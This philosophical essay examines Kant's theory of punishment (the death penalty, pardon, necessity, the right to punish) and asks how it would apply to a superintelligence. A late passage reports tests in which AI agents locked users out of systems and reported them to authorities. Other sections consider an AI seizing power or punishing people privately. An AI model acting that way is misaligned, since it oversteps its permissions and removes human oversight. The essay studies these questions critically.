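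Equality in kind and Waldron's version give different results for a thief, a torturer and a man who has killed a hundred people. Under equality in kind, the state should take from the thief what he took from his victim. If he stole a coat, returning it is only restitution, so the state would have to take a second coat. That would ruin a poor thief, barely affect a rich one and be impossible if the thief owned nothing. Waldron's version works better because the court would base the punishment on the insecurity that theft causes. Kant's convict experiences some of that insecurity because he depends on others for every meal. But letting officials seize his belongings without warning for a year would also qualify, and ten years might too. The court would know what the punishment should be like, but not how much of it to impose.

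Equality in kind clearly requires torturing the torturer, which Kant rejects. Under Waldron's version, a court would match the punishment to whatever makes torture wrong. Suppose that is the pain, the terror and the complete helplessness of being in the power of someone who wants you to suffer. The more accurate this description becomes, the more the matching punishment looks like torture. A court can avoid that by describing the wrong more abstractly, perhaps as a loss of control over one's life, which prison would match. But prison would then match nearly every other serious crime too. Waldron accepts that his principle is not an algorithm and that people who disagree about why a crime is wrong will disagree about its punishment. He also thinks that other aims of the penal system may outweigh the principle. That is sensible advice for a judge, but it gives up the definiteness that was Kant's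 reason for adopting the ius talionis.

A man who has killed a hundred people can die only once. If his death equals his crime, executing someone who killed one person seems a hundred times too severe, and if one death equals one murder, ninety-nine murders go unpunished. Waldron avoids this problem by denying that the ius talionis measures amounts. But most people think a hundred murders are much worse than one, and a theory of how much to punish should account for that. A superintelligence might be able to kill the man more than once. If it could stop his heart and revive him, equality in kind would seem to be a reason to do so ninety-nine times before letting him die.

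### The argument for execution

Kant's argument for executing murderers (6:333) is short. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A court must make the punishment equal to the crime.
2. To be equal to a crime, a punishment must be like it.
3. No life, however wretched, is like death.
4. Therefore only death equals murder, and a court must execute the murderer.

He adds that there is "no substitute" that would satisfy justice, and then moves on to the last murderer on the island.

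The second premise is the most problematic. Kissing the victim's hand as punishment for an insult, or doing forced labour for stealing a coat, only loosely resembles the crime. If Kant accepts a rough equivalence in those cases, he needs a reason for refusing one for murder. V. T. Sarver, whom Yost discusses, argues that Kant should have used the proportional version throughout, and that it does not require the death penalty.

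Yost answers that a court should repeat the deed on the offender whenever that is possible and permissible, because the court then doesn't have to estimate how severe the crime or the punishment is, and so avoids the irrelevant considerations that worried Kant. Mistakes also do more injustice when punishments are heavier, so exactness matters more for worse crimes. Murder is one of the worst, and in Yost's view it differs in kind from the others because it destroys the victim's capacity to choose anything, whereas lying or robbery interferes with only some of her choices.

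This is the best available reason for treating murder differently, though execution matches the crime less exactly than it seems to. A young murderer loses fifty years of life and an old one perhaps two, however many years their victims lost. Yost's fallback argument is that even if courts only matched a scale of penalties to a scale of crimes, the worst crime would receive the worst penalty, and execution is the worst penalty that morality allows. But if execution were impermissible, life imprisonment would become the worst permissible penalty and would be the punishment for murder instead. The fallback therefore depends on showing that the state may execute people.

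The third premise, that no life resembles death, is more plausible. A prisoner serving life can still read, repent and look forward to things. Waldron suggests that killing may be wrong because it ends a person's conscious direction of her own life, in which case an irreversible coma, or possibly some very restrictive confinement, would be enough like death. The coma seems to be a counterexample to Kant's premise, but it does little to help opponents of the death penalty, since few people would think a permanent coma kinder than hanging.

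Kant supports his conclusion with an example from the Jacobite rising of 1745, in which Scottish rebels tried to restore the House of Stuart to the British throne. He supposes that some of them, such as Lord Balmerino, believed they were doing their duty, while others were out for themselves, and that a court lets each rebel choose between death and convict labour. Kant says that the man of honour would choose death, because he values honour more than life, and the scoundrel would choose labour, because he prefers a life of shame to death. If the court sentences both to death, the man of honour suffers less than the scoundrel, as he deserves. If it sentences both to labour, it punishes the man of honour too harshly and the scoundrel too lightly. Kant infers that death is the best equaliser, because it punishes each man in proportion to his inner wickedness.

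The example does not support the second premise. The rebels may not have killed anyone, so executing them may not match what they did. Kant compares how much the sentence hurts each man, which is the proportional measure he used for insults. The example also works only if wicked people want to live more than decent people do. A murderer who wants to die would suffer little, and a reluctant rebel with small children might suffer more than anyone. Yost also doubts that Kant's reasoning justifies executing rebels, because the state can punish them only if they fail, and then they have not destroyed the legal order.

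Kant also remarks (6:334) that people would laugh at a condemned murderer who complained that his sentence was excessive, but as Waldron says, this doesn't show that anyone has a duty to kill him.

### Beccaria and the problem of consent

The Italian reformer Cesare Beccaria caused a sensation throughout Europe when he called for abolishing the death penalty in *On Crimes and Punishments* (1764). As Kant reports it, Beccaria's argument is that the original contract that founds a state cannot include a death penalty, because everyone would have had to consent to lose his life if he murdered someone. Nobody can consent to that, the argument goes, because nobody has the right to dispose of his own life. Kant calls this sophistry and accuses Beccaria of affected humanity.

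Kant replies (6:335) that "no one suffers punishment because he has willed it". A criminal suffers it because he has willed a punishable action. A motorist who votes for speed limits and then drives too fast has chosen to speed but not to be fined. If the right to punish him rested on his willingness to pay, he could escape by being unwilling, and every criminal would be his own judge. Kant adds that a murderer may judge through his own reason that he has to forfeit his life, but this judgment is different from deciding to kill himself.

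Kant also separates the lawgiver from the criminal. When a person helps to make a penal law, the lawgiver is the pure reason in that person, which Kant calls *homo noumenon*. The law applies to the same person as someone capable of crime, *homo phaenomenon*. The criminal has no part in making the law, so he does not sentence himself.

Ataner, in *Kant on Capital Punishment and Suicide*, objects that the lawmaker and the criminal share a body, so if the state hangs the criminal, the lawmaker dies as well. Kant's other reply shows that a murderer does not have to agree to his sentence. But Ataner thinks Beccaria was asking whether a rational citizen, before committing any crime, could agree to a law under which the state might kill her. That is a fair question to put to Kant, because he holds that a law is unjust if a whole people could not possibly consent to it (8:297).

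Ataner argues that Kant's prohibition of suicide also rules out the death penalty. In the *Doctrine of Virtue* (6:422–423), Kant writes that killing oneself roots out morality from the world, as far as one can. Ataner takes him to mean that reason cannot make its own destruction an end without contradicting itself. The same reason governs private conduct and makes public laws, so it cannot make a law whose purpose is the death of a rational being. A criminal is still a rational being, because otherwise the state could not hold him responsible.

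The comparison with suicide seems strained. Someone who kills himself intends to die, but someone who votes for a death penalty may hope that nobody will ever suffer it. Kant also allows a state to send citizens to war knowing that some of them will die. Ataner accepts killing in self-defence and altruistic self-sacrifice, but insists that execution is different because its purpose is death. A retributivist could answer that its purpose is to give the murderer what he deserves.

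Ataner's second argument, which is harder to answer, is that a court may use force only to restrict outer freedom, as prison and fines do. Execution also destroys the person's inner freedom, over which the law has no authority, and it leaves nobody for the state to coerce. Shooting a gunman to stop an attack destroys his inner freedom too, but Kant's argument for coercion allows force that stops a wrong, and an execution comes too late to do that.

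### Would execution violate the murderer's dignity?

Kant writes that a criminal's innate personality protects him from being treated as a thing, even when he loses his civil personality, meaning his standing as a citizen (6:331). Executing him turns him into a corpse, which seems an extreme way of treating him as a thing. This objection to the death penalty is important for Kant's defenders because it rests on one of Kant's own categorical requirements rather than on the good that mercy might do.

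Yost replies that if execution were wrong simply because it takes away freedom, prison would be wrong too. He adds that, for Kant, people have dignity because they are free and rational, not because they are alive. In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, a prince threatens to execute a man unless he gives false testimony against a neighbour, and the man recognises that he could refuse. Yost concludes that life has less value than acting rightly and that there is no absolute right to it. But this shows only that I may have to give up my life to avoid doing wrong, which is compatible with other people having no right to take it. Yost admits that some presumption against state killing may survive.

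To overcome that presumption, Yost proposes that a punishment violates dignity only if a person who willed rationally could not will it for herself. He then asks what Kant's man of honour would choose if he had committed murder. By murdering, the man has denied that his victim's freedom had any claim on him. This has permanently stained his honour, he knows that he could murder again, and he is forbidden to commit suicide. Yost argues that he would therefore welcome execution. Since any person acting freely would choose the same, a state that spared a murderer would degrade her by keeping her alive in dishonour.

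Replacing rebellion with murder changes Kant's example more than Yost allows. Kant's honourable rebel thinks he did his duty, and he chooses death to avoid the shame of convict labour. Nothing suggests that he would prefer death to living with guilt. An honourable murderer might well decide that she owed her victim's children thirty years of work. Yost does show that a rational person could accept execution without thinking herself worthless, so an appeal to dignity does not settle whether the death penalty is justified. But he gives no proof that every murderer, thinking clearly, would ask to be executed, so his claim that mercy degrades the murderer has little support.

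### Limits on cruelty

Kant requires that the murderer's death be free of any mistreatment that would make the humanity in the person suffering it abominable (6:333). In the *Doctrine of Virtue* (6:463), he condemns punishments that dishonour humanity itself, such as quartering a man or cutting off his nose and ears, and says they make spectators ashamed to belong to a species that can be treated that way. These restrictions were substantial, since according to Stuckenberg, executions in Kant's time often included added torments, such as tearing at the condemned man with red-hot tongs.

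Hugo Bedau, whom Waldron discusses, thinks that these restrictions undermine the argument for execution. If the state need not copy a murderer's brutality, why must it copy the killing? Waldron answers that the ius talionis can still justify an execution if killing is the feature of the crime that the state has reason to reproduce. But Bedau seems right that equality can no longer be the whole argument, because Kant also needs to explain why hanging a man respects his humanity when quartering him does not.

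The writers discussed here all assume human courts. Suppose that a superintelligence could reconstruct what a murdered woman felt in her last hour and, before executing her killer, make him feel exactly the same without leaving a mark on him. Equality in kind would favour this over a quick hanging. The superintelligence could also overcome many of the practical obstacles that led Kant to accept substitute punishments. Yost mentions a blind man who blinds someone else. No ordinary court could punish him in kind, but a sufficiently advanced machine might restore his sight and then take it away.

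Whether Kant's limits would stop the machine depends on the reason for them. Waldron thinks that Kant forbids torture because it would corrupt the people who inflict it, and Waldron himself opposes sexual punishments because they would encourage sadism among officials. Those reasons might not apply to a machine that took no pleasure in cruelty, and if it punished in secret, there would be no spectators to feel ashamed. But at 6:333 Kant refers to the humanity of the person who suffers, which does not depend on who is punishing him or who is watching. If the last hour reduced the woman to a creature who could think of nothing but pain, an exact copy would do the same to her killer, so its accuracy would make it impermissible. The same reasoning should rule out killing a man a hundred times, since the first ninety-nine deaths would be mistreatment before the last.

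The limits would give less protection to someone whose crime hurt the victim without degrading them. An enforcer might break the arm of a man who broke someone's arm, or give a stalker exactly as many weeks of fear as he caused, and Kant does not clearly forbid either punishment at 6:333 or 6:463. He never defines the mistreatment he rules out, and the punishments he proposes suggest a high threshold for it. He accepts penal slavery and harsh solitary confinement. An enforcer that learned from his examples what counts as degrading would refuse to cut off a man's ears but would be willing to castrate a rapist.

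## Pardon, exceptions and cases of necessity

Kant argues that murderers must die, but he then allows the sovereign to spare some of them. He also doubts whether the state may execute a mother who kills her newborn child or an officer who kills in a duel. He denies that a court can punish a shipwrecked man who drowns another to save himself, and he gives the sovereign a narrow right of pardon. Some of these exceptions only change the penalty, while others let the wrongdoer go free, so they don't all count equally against a strict duty to punish.

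### Too many accomplices

Kant holds that anyone who commits a murder, orders it or is an accomplice in it must die (6:334). He then imagines a murder with so many accomplices that executing them all would soon leave the state without subjects. To keep the state from dissolving, the sovereign may take over the role of judge and impose another sentence, such as deportation, by decree rather than by making a law. Kant's main reason is that people would otherwise return to the state of nature, which is far worse because it has no public justice. He adds that the sight of a slaughterhouse would dull the people's feelings. By deportation he means banishment to a province abroad where the convicts have none of the rights of citizens (6:338), which may be why he thinks it preserves the population.

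Mertens finds it astonishing that a consideration about the future should override a supposedly categorical law. Kant rejects the medical college's proposal to spare one man in exchange for useful knowledge, yet he allows a crowd of murderers to live because the state needs them.

But the two cases differ, because the college offered the court something other than justice, whereas a sovereign who spares the accomplices preserves the courts themselves. In *Theory and Practice* (1793), Kant calls people's right under coercive public laws the highest formal condition of all their other external duties (8:289). If that is true, the duty to punish depends on such laws, and a sovereign who destroyed the state to carry out a sentence would destroy the source of that duty. Kant does not make this argument at 6:334. It fits his remark about the state of nature, but it does not explain why he worries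 about people's feelings.

Mertens also asks why the people may not revolt against a ruler who endangers the state, if a sovereign may set aside the law on murder to save it. Kant would probably reply that a revolt dissolves the state. The exception lets the existing authority preserve itself but gives nobody else permission to act outside the law.

### The mother and the officer

Kant then discusses two crimes of honour (6:335–337). An unmarried woman kills her newborn child to escape disgrace, and a junior officer kills a fellow soldier in a duel because his comrades would think him a coward if he ignored an insult. According to Kant, legislation cannot remove either disgrace, so it seems that these people are in a state of nature and that the state may punish them, but not with death.

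Kant's argument about the child is appalling. He writes that a child born outside marriage is born outside the law and has stolen into the commonwealth like contraband, so the commonwealth can ignore its existence and therefore also its destruction. But if anyone broke a law, it was the parents. Kant also says that every human being has an innate right to freedom just by being human (6:237), and he doesn't make that right depend on whether the person's parents were married. Mertens points out that elsewhere Kant calls children persons endowed with freedom, whom their parents have a duty to preserve.

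Placing the child in a state of nature would not help Kant either. *Legal Obligation, Criminal Wrongdoing, and Necessity* (Newhouse, 2023) explains that people in Kant's state of nature cannot yet have property in external things, but they already have a right not to have their bodies attacked. Also, if the state could ignore the child's death, it could do so whoever the killer was, including a burglar who wanted to stop the child crying. Kant was looking for a reason to spare the mother, and her shame is the only part of his argument that applies to her in particular.

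Mertens doubts that shame is a good enough reason. A legislature can abolish the legal distinction between legitimate and illegitimate children, and states did eventually suppress duelling, so the law can do more than Kant claims. It is also unclear why honour should excuse only unmarried mothers and insulted officers, when people kill for honour in many other situations. The officer has a slightly better case than the mother, because his opponent, unlike the child, agreed to take the same risk.

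Kant may not have accepted the lenient conclusion. Timmermann (2022), in *The Quandary of Infanticide in Kant's 'Doctrine of Right'*, distinguishes a reading on which infanticide is not murder from one on which leniency is right only while social attitudes remain barbaric. According to Campbell, Timmermann thinks Kant would execute both the mother and the officer, though Campbell and several others disagree. *The Problem of Infanticide in the Metaphysics of Morals* attributes the troublesome sentences to Beccaria, whom Kant has just been attacking, and reads Kant as reporting views he rejects.

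Kant's resolution of the difficulty seems to favour the harsher reading. He says that the categorical imperative of penal justice remains in force, and he blames "barbarous and undeveloped" legislation for the gap between what honour demands and what the law demands. This sounds more like an explanation of why a just sentence will seem unjust to the public than like an exemption from it. The crimes of honour are therefore weak evidence that Kant limited the duty to punish.

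### The shipwrecked man

The shipwreck case (6:235–236) is clearer. A plank can keep only one man afloat, and a man in the water pushes off another who has already reached it. Kant denies that the man in the water has any right to do this, because a right to kill someone who is doing him no harm would contradict the doctrine of right. In Mertens's reconstruction of the contradiction, such a right would give the man on the plank a duty to give way, but he also has a right to defend himself, and he cannot have both.

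Many jurists had been more permissive than Kant. In the seventeenth century, Samuel Pufendorf thought that someone escaping mortal danger could even push aside a lame man in his way.

Kant nevertheless thinks that no penal law can threaten the shipwrecked man with death. The threat of an uncertain execution could not stop him when he would otherwise certainly drown. He is therefore culpable but unpunishable. Those who argue that Kant's theory has a deterrent element often cite this conclusion. It is consistent with the island case, because a threat could have stopped that murderer when he was deciding whether to kill.

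Better policing would not make much difference to the shipwrecked man. Mertens quotes Thomas Hobbes's observation that such a man dies at once if he obeys the law and later if he breaks it, so he gains time by breaking it. Even if a superintelligence caught every killer, the threat of execution could not outweigh that of drowning. The threat of prolonged torture might, but Kant's limits on cruelty rule that out.

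Mertens thinks Kant should have let the courts convict someone who kills another person to avoid drowning. Some people would rather drown than kill, much as the man in Kant's example of the prince could refuse to lie even under threat of death. In *R. v. Dudley and Stephens* (1884), an English court convicted two shipwrecked sailors who had killed and eaten a companion, and the Crown then used its prerogative of mercy. Convicting the sailors and then showing them mercy affirmed that the killing was wrong without hanging anyone. Kant could not have recommended this, because he does not let a sovereign pardon one subject for killing another.

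### The right of pardon

Kant calls the right to pardon, either by reducing a punishment or by remitting it entirely, the most slippery of all the sovereign's rights (6:337). The sovereign may not pardon crimes that subjects commit against one another, because leaving those unpunished is the greatest wrong he can do to his subjects. He may pardon only a wrong against himself, and not even then if it would endanger the people's security. For example, a king may pardon a man whose plot to humiliate him failed, but not if the man is likely to try again with an army.

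The accomplices do not fit this rule, as Mertens notices, because murder is a crime of one subject against another. Although deportation is a punishment, Kant counts a reduced sentence as clemency. At 6:334 he describes the sovereign's decree in those terms and adds that it can apply only in individual cases. Either he contradicted himself within a few pages or he thought necessity can override the limit on pardons. The second explanation is more charitable, and he does call the accomplices a case of necessity.

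### Is there a common principle?

According to Mertens, the four kinds of killing all fall at the edge of the law, where the killer is culpable but the criminal law has lost its force. This describes the shipwrecked man well but is less accurate for the accomplices, because the law was in force when they joined the murder and the threat of execution could have deterred each of them. Their case is difficult because the state could not survive carrying out the threat.

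Campbell proposes that a state may punish people only for breaking laws they were able to follow. Respect for the moral law could have moved the shipwrecked man to accept drowning, so he is still to blame. But the state can offer him only outward incentives, and none is strong enough. This explains well how someone can be culpable and unpunishable at once. Campbell extends the explanation to crimes of honour, where disobeying social expectations could bring ostracism or violence. The explanation is weaker there, since the fear of hanging may well have stopped some mothers and officers, and it does not apply to the accomplices at all.

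Newhouse's theory of legal obligation suggests a similar explanation. Legislation creates a new duty by giving people a choice between freedom under law and losing their freedom, so it creates no duty for someone who cannot have freedom under law whatever he does. A drowning man seems to be in that position. He would still wrong the man on the plank by pushing him off, because that man's right to his own body does not come from legislation. But this explanation, too, covers only people who were trapped when they acted.

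Lafleur (2022), in *Kantian Punishment and Ethics*, gives up the search for a strict principle and treats Kant's awkward examples as "impure ethics", practical morality that draws on experience as well as pure reason. That may be right about duelling, which depended on the customs of Kant's day. It is less plausible for the plank, since people will always fear drowning, or for the accomplices, since Kant's reason for sparing them comes from the core of his political theory.

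Kant's exceptions probably do not rest on a single principle. The shipwrecked man goes free because no threat could have guided him, even though punishing him would not endanger the state. The accomplices escape death because executing them would end the rightful condition. Concern for preserving that condition also seems to explain the ban on pardons that threaten public security, so it can count in favour of punishment as well as against it.

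The accomplices case therefore supports only a narrow limit on the duty to punish. The sovereign gives up the ius talionis, since deportation is not equal to murder, but he must still punish the accomplices. If even deporting them would destroy the state, the same reasoning would seem to allow a lighter penalty or none, though Kant does not say so.

### A guilty population

In a hypothetical country of ten million adults, six million took part in murdering a minority. Some did the shooting, and the others drew up lists, drove lorries or guarded the roads. A court could rightly convict them all as murderers or accomplices. Widespread selfishness or cowardice would not be enough, because these are not crimes. Neither Kant nor the interpreters above discuss a case like this, so what follows extends 6:334.

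At 6:334, on the page after the island case, Kant allows the sovereign to reject punishments that would destroy the state. A reader who overlooks this passage and thinks that the duty to punish and the ius talionis have no exceptions would have to conclude that the state must execute six million people, even if it collapsed as a result. She could appeal to the island case and argue that this state, too, should carry out the executions and then cease to exist.

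If the exception applies, it permits a different sentence but not an amnesty. Deportation would be difficult, because four million people would have to transport and guard six million convicts. Forced labour would keep the convicts in the country, but they would lose their civil standing, so the state would still lose most of its citizens. Since Kant wants to preserve a working state, he should favour a punishment that leaves enough people able to serve as jurors, teachers and officials.

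The sovereign might instead execute as many criminals as the state could bear to lose and spare the rest. He would presumably spare the doctors and engineers and hang equally guilty people with no useful skills, which would resemble the medical college's bargain. Kant refers to another sentence for the criminals and says nothing about executing some of them first. A Kantian sovereign who cannot execute all the equally guilty therefore has good reason to reduce the sentence for all of them.

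But the exception protects the guilty only because the state needs them. A human government that killed six million of its ten million adults probably could not bring in the harvest or keep its courts open. A superintelligence might manage both with the remaining four million, in which case the condition for leniency would not hold. The more of a society's work it could do, the more guilty people it could execute without returning anyone to the state of nature. Kant's worry about the spectacle would not restrain it much either if it could carry out the executions in secret.

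## Who has the right to punish

Even if a murderer deserves to die, that does not give everyone who knows what he did the right to kill him. Kant defines the right to punish as a ruler's right against a subject (6:331), so a superintelligence could rightfully carry out the penalties he prescribes only if it ruled the people it punished or acted for someone who did. It might be a private agent, an official of a human state, a foreign power or a ruler. Kant and the interpreters below do not discuss machines in these positions, so what follows extends Kant's views about people and states.

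### Rulers and subjects

Schroeder (2022) argues in *Kant's Retribution* that people may resist an attacker even in a state of nature, but that punishment exists only in a civil condition, because the relation of ruler to subject exists only there. A householder who goes to a burglar's flat the day after the burglary and breaks his arm is therefore committing assault, however well the injury matches the crime.

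Schroeder argues that crime, too, exists only in a civil condition, since Kant describes it as breaking a public law (6:331). That may go too far, because Kant also defines a crime more broadly as an intentional transgression (6:224) and says that every deed that violates a person's right deserves punishment (6:460). So a killing in a place without courts could deserve a punishment that nobody there has the right to inflict.

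Kant's argument against the state of nature counts against vigilantes even if they accept his definition of punishment and call what they do something else, since it rules out subjecting people to anyone's private judgment. Even a machine that never accused the wrong person would be like Ripstein's kind master, because people would still be subject to its private judgment. The argument is weakest in a plain case of murder, where there seems to be little to decide. Even then, someone has to choose the penalty, and the ius talionis often doesn't settle how severe it should be.

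Kant infers from his definition that nobody may punish a head of state (6:331). Schroeder explains that the ruler holds the supreme power to coerce, so if the state punished him, he would have to punish himself. Kant does let the lawgiver depose the executive ruler, but not punish him (6:317).

This contradiction disappears once a ruler has left office, yet Kant still forbids punishing him. In *Kant's Philosophy of Law* (Hastie's translation), he argues that whatever someone did as sovereign counts outwardly as rightful, because the sovereign was the source of the laws. Kant seems to mean that no court had authority over the sovereign when he acted. He can't mean that sovereigns never act unjustly, since he calls that idea appalling when he finds it in Hobbes (8:303–304). Kant's argument is a weaker defence of a president who broke laws made by a legislature, since the president was never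 their source.

Kant finds the formal executions of Charles I and Louis XVI more horrifying than an assassination. In his view, people who murder a king because they fear his return make an exception to a rule they still recognise. If they try him and behead him, they turn their violence into a principle and set themselves above the lawgiver to whom they owe their existence as a people. It seems to follow that a Kantian superintelligence would have to leave a murderous tyrant unpunished, and that holding a trial before killing him would make matters worse. Many readers will think this a good reason to reject Kant's view of sovereigns.

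### A private avenger

In the *Doctrine of Virtue* (6:460), Kant accepts that punishment avenges a crime and does more than repair the damage. But he says that only a court distinct from the injured person may punish, and that it must enforce the law of a common superior. If we consider people as subject only to laws of reason, not civil laws, then only God may punish them. His account therefore rules out vengeance by the victim and by anyone else who lacks public authority, even a superintelligence that nobody has harmed.

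Kant gives two further reasons for people to be forgiving. They have enough guilt of their own to need pardon, and nobody may punish out of hatred. Neither reason would restrain a machine that had done no wrong and hated no one. Kant leaves vengeance to God as the supreme moral lawgiver. Such a machine might compare itself to God, but an agent that merely accepts the moral law has no better claim to be its supreme lawgiver than an upright person does.

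A private agent may still act against crime, and Kant warns against confusing forgiveness with meek tolerance of wrongs (6:461). A machine could lock a poisoner out of his laboratory and send his notes to the police. But if it then kept him out for ten years because he deserved to lose the laboratory, it would be punishing him.

Developers have observed much more modest forms of private initiative in existing AI systems. Anthropic described some in a May 2025 safety report, the system card for its model Claude Opus 4. Testers placed the model in scenarios where the people it worked for were doing something seriously wrong, gave it access to a command line, and told it something like "take initiative" or "act boldly". It often locked users out of computer systems or emailed journalists and law enforcement. In one scenario, it found apparently falsified clinical trial results at a fictional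 drug company and reported them to the US Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic noted that earlier models had done such things too, though less readily.

In their 2025 paper *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, Kushal Agrawal and colleagues staged misconduct for a range of models and found that model families differed widely in how often they reported it. Models reported more often when prompted to act morally, and less often when given a more complex task or more tools and a detailed workflow. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a tool that uses one AI system to test others in simulated situations. Some of the models tested tried to report companies for plainly harmless conduct, such as putting sugar in sweets. Anthropic suggested that the models might be following familiar story patterns rather than acting on a coherent concern about harm.

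These tests are not evidence that AI systems want wrongdoers to suffer. A system that sends evidence to a regulator leaves the verdict and the penalty to others, and one that locks a user out may be trying to stop the harm. Developers have still restricted such behaviour. In the September 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI instructs its models not to enforce laws or morality, and gives whistleblowing and vigilantism as examples. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic accepts that unauthorised reporting of severe misconduct could be justified in principle. But it asks Claude to rule this out for now, partly because Claude's judgment is not yet good enough and mistakes could be serious.

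### An official of a human state

A human state could appoint a superintelligence as an official and authorise it to enforce the law. As an official, it would have a duty to punish, but only within the limits of public law. Kant allows the police to search a private house only in a case of necessity and with a higher authority's permission (6:325), so the superintelligence could not search every home in the city merely because it was good at finding murderers.

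Suppose that parliament has replaced the death penalty with life imprisonment, and that the machine in charge of the prisons agrees with Kant that murderers must be executed. *The Postulate of Public Right* (Capps and Rivers 2024) argues that Kant's constitution is largely procedural, so the innate right to freedom does not generally permit judges to review the content of legislation, except in rare cases of egregious injustice against persons. Life imprisonment is still punishment, so the machine could not invoke this exception by citing Kant's view that leaving crimes between subjects unpunished is the greatest wrong a sovereign can do to them (6:337). Also, even when a ruler breaks the law, Kant permits subjects to complain but not to resist (6:319). The machine could therefore argue for bringing back the death penalty, but it would have to carry out the life sentences until the law changed.

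Kant is more restrictive about who may decide that someone is guilty (6:317). Neither the lawgiver nor the executive ruler may do so. The people must judge their own members through fellow citizens they have freely chosen for the case, which in practice means a jury. He reasons that if the government gave the verdict, it might do the defendant an injustice, because the people would not be judging themselves. A defendant judged by a machine that a ministry had appointed would have the same complaint, even if the machine made fewer mistakes than a jury.

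The people could choose the machine themselves only if it were a fellow citizen, and Kant requires active citizens to be independent, meaning that they don't owe their existence and support to another person's choice (6:314–315). He used this requirement to exclude servants and all women, which is indefensible. It applies more naturally to a machine that a company can retrain or switch off, but it would not exclude one that nobody could control. Kant lets a court apply the law once the jury has established the facts, and nothing at 6:317 clearly prevents a machine from helping the court do this.

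### A foreign power

Kant holds that no war between independent states can be a war of punishment, because punishment takes place only between a superior and those subject to him (6:347). A superintelligence with its own territory, or one acting for a single country, would therefore have no right to punish another state. By "superior" Kant means someone with legal authority, and greater strength would not give a superintelligence that authority, just as it does not give a large state authority over a small neighbour.

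Kant does not allow one state to punish another. A state that wins a war may not make the loser pay for it, because the winner would then be treating the war as a punishment (6:348). States may join forces against what Kant calls an unjust enemy, one whose conduct would make peace impossible if every state behaved that way. They may deprive it of the power to wage war, and even make its people adopt a more peaceful constitution, but they may not abolish the state and divide its land (6:349). On these terms, a foreign superintelligence could help disarm an aggressor but could not then execute its generals as punishment.

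Kant also asks whether foreign powers may restore an overthrown king just so that his people's crime does not go unavenged (6:323). He defers the question to his discussion of the right of nations, but his ban on punitive war seems to rule this out for a power that wants only to avenge the crime. There is also no world government that could authorise the superintelligence to punish. Capps and Rivers read Kant as wanting a rather loose confederation of republics, not a federal state.

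### A ruler that took power by force

A superintelligence determined to punish might try to become a ruler. Two of Kant's claims seem to help it. People in a state of nature may force one another into a rightful condition (6:312), and once a revolution has succeeded, subjects must obey the new government (6:322–323).

The permission at 6:312 does not cover the overthrow of a working state. Its citizens already live under common courts, and a machine that overthrew those courts would destroy one rightful condition to create another. But the machine might argue that it is in a state of nature with humanity, because no human court can hold it to account, and that it may therefore force people to accept a common legal order.

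But Capps and Rivers point out that people owe each other the duty to enter such an order. The humans could therefore equally demand that the machine submit to their courts. Their demand seems better because the machine could submit without destroying anyone's rights, whereas the humans could accept its proposal only by giving up the legal order they have. A right to make others live under common laws also doesn't include a right to be the lawmaker.

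The machine might then offer to govern states, which have no common court. Kant feared a world monarchy because he thought laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, and that a soulless despotism would finally collapse into anarchy (8:367). A superintelligence might enforce its laws equally well everywhere, so its despotism might never collapse. Kant says subjects who cannot punish their head of state can still withdraw from his rule, but under a world ruler they would have nowhere to go.

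Kant also condemns seizing power. He argues that no law could permit subjects to resist the supreme lawgiver, because a lawgiver whom they could lawfully resist would not be supreme. If the people judged a dispute between themselves and their sovereign, they would be judging their own case, and so would a superintelligence that decided the government was unfit to rule. Kant says that people must put up even with abuses they find unbearable, and that anyone who attempts to overthrow the sovereign commits high treason (6:320). A superintelligence that sincerely followed Kant would therefore not seize power, even if it expected to administer justice perfectly.

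Human conspirators might still overthrow a government and put a superintelligence in charge, or the machine might adopt Kant's principles only after taking over. Kant says that subjects must obey a new constitution as good citizens even if it began unlawfully. He discourages them from asking whether power or law came first in their state (6:318–319), and he thinks a rightful condition can in practice begin only with force (8:371). So if people rebelled against the machine because of how it came to power, Kant would say they were doing wrong too.

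The machine also seems to gain the right to punish its people. The definition at 6:331 requires only a ruler and a subject, which the new government and its people appear to be. Kant doesn't suggest that a court in revolutionary France had to release a thief because the king's overthrow had been unlawful. And if the new government could not punish anyone, it would struggle to maintain a legal order at all.

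On the other hand, Kant distinguishes the duty to obey a new ruler from that ruler's right to govern. He writes that if a dethroned monarch tries to regain his throne, his right to it remains, because the rebellion was unjust. His former subjects must therefore obey a government that has taken what still belongs to him. Perhaps they owe the usurper only the sort of obedience travellers might give a border guard who forged his appointment papers. They might have good reason not to resist the guard while denying that he was entitled to the job.

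This shows that a usurper wrongs the old ruler, but not that he lacks the right to punish thieves. Kant has no category of rulers whom people must obey but who may not enforce the law. He would probably have to accept that a machine that had established a working legal order could punish people who broke its laws.

That conclusion is disturbing, partly because Kant does not explain when a revolution has succeeded. A soldier who defends parliament against the machine on Monday is doing his duty. If the machine has founded a new constitution by Thursday, he commits treason by continuing to fight, and the machine may execute him for it. It presumably may not punish him for fighting on Monday, when he was defending the lawful state. But if both sides claim to govern on Wednesday, Kant gives the soldier no way to tell which to obey.

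A machine that merely controlled people would not have founded a constitution. In his *Anthropology* (7:330–331), Kant distinguishes despotism, which combines law and force without freedom, from barbarism, which is force without law or freedom. Ripstein argues in his 2009 book *Force and Freedom* that people living under barbarism have no state at all, rather than a defective one. If that is right, a machine that sent drones to kill anyone it judged wicked would not become a ruler, however completely it controlled the country. Capps and Rivers describe public right as the laws that a society must publicise and enforce to create a rightful condition (6:311). Secret laws and secret trials cannot do this. So a machine that executed murderers in secret to spare the public's feelings would undermine its claim to be executing them as a ruler.

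### The general will, separate powers and juries

Kant requires three things of a proper state beyond published laws (6:313–318). The united will of the people must make the laws, because the people can do no wrong to themselves when they all decide the same thing for everyone. A separate executive must carry out the laws, since an executive that also makes them is despotic. Citizens must decide who is guilty. A superintelligence that made the laws, judged the suspects and ran the prisons would violate all three requirements.

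These can't all be conditions for having the right to punish. Kant lived in Prussia, where the king made the laws and no jury gave verdicts, and he did not think its courts had to free their murderers. Jacobsen (2024), in *Power, Principle, and Progress*, reads him as treating actual legal orders as imperfect expressions of an ideal republic towards which history is moving. Capps and Rivers likewise think that, for Kant, real legal systems must express this ideal, although they fall short of it. On either reading, a machine's government could be badly defective and still have authority.

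Campbell interprets the requirement of a general will more strictly, holding that coercive laws should represent the citizens' general will to be authoritative. But a law can represent the general will without a vote, since Kant's test is only whether a whole people could possibly agree to it (8:297). A superintelligence could apply this test to its own penal code and approve the code without consulting anyone. Used this way, the test does little to protect people from a ruler that is mistaken about what they could agree to.

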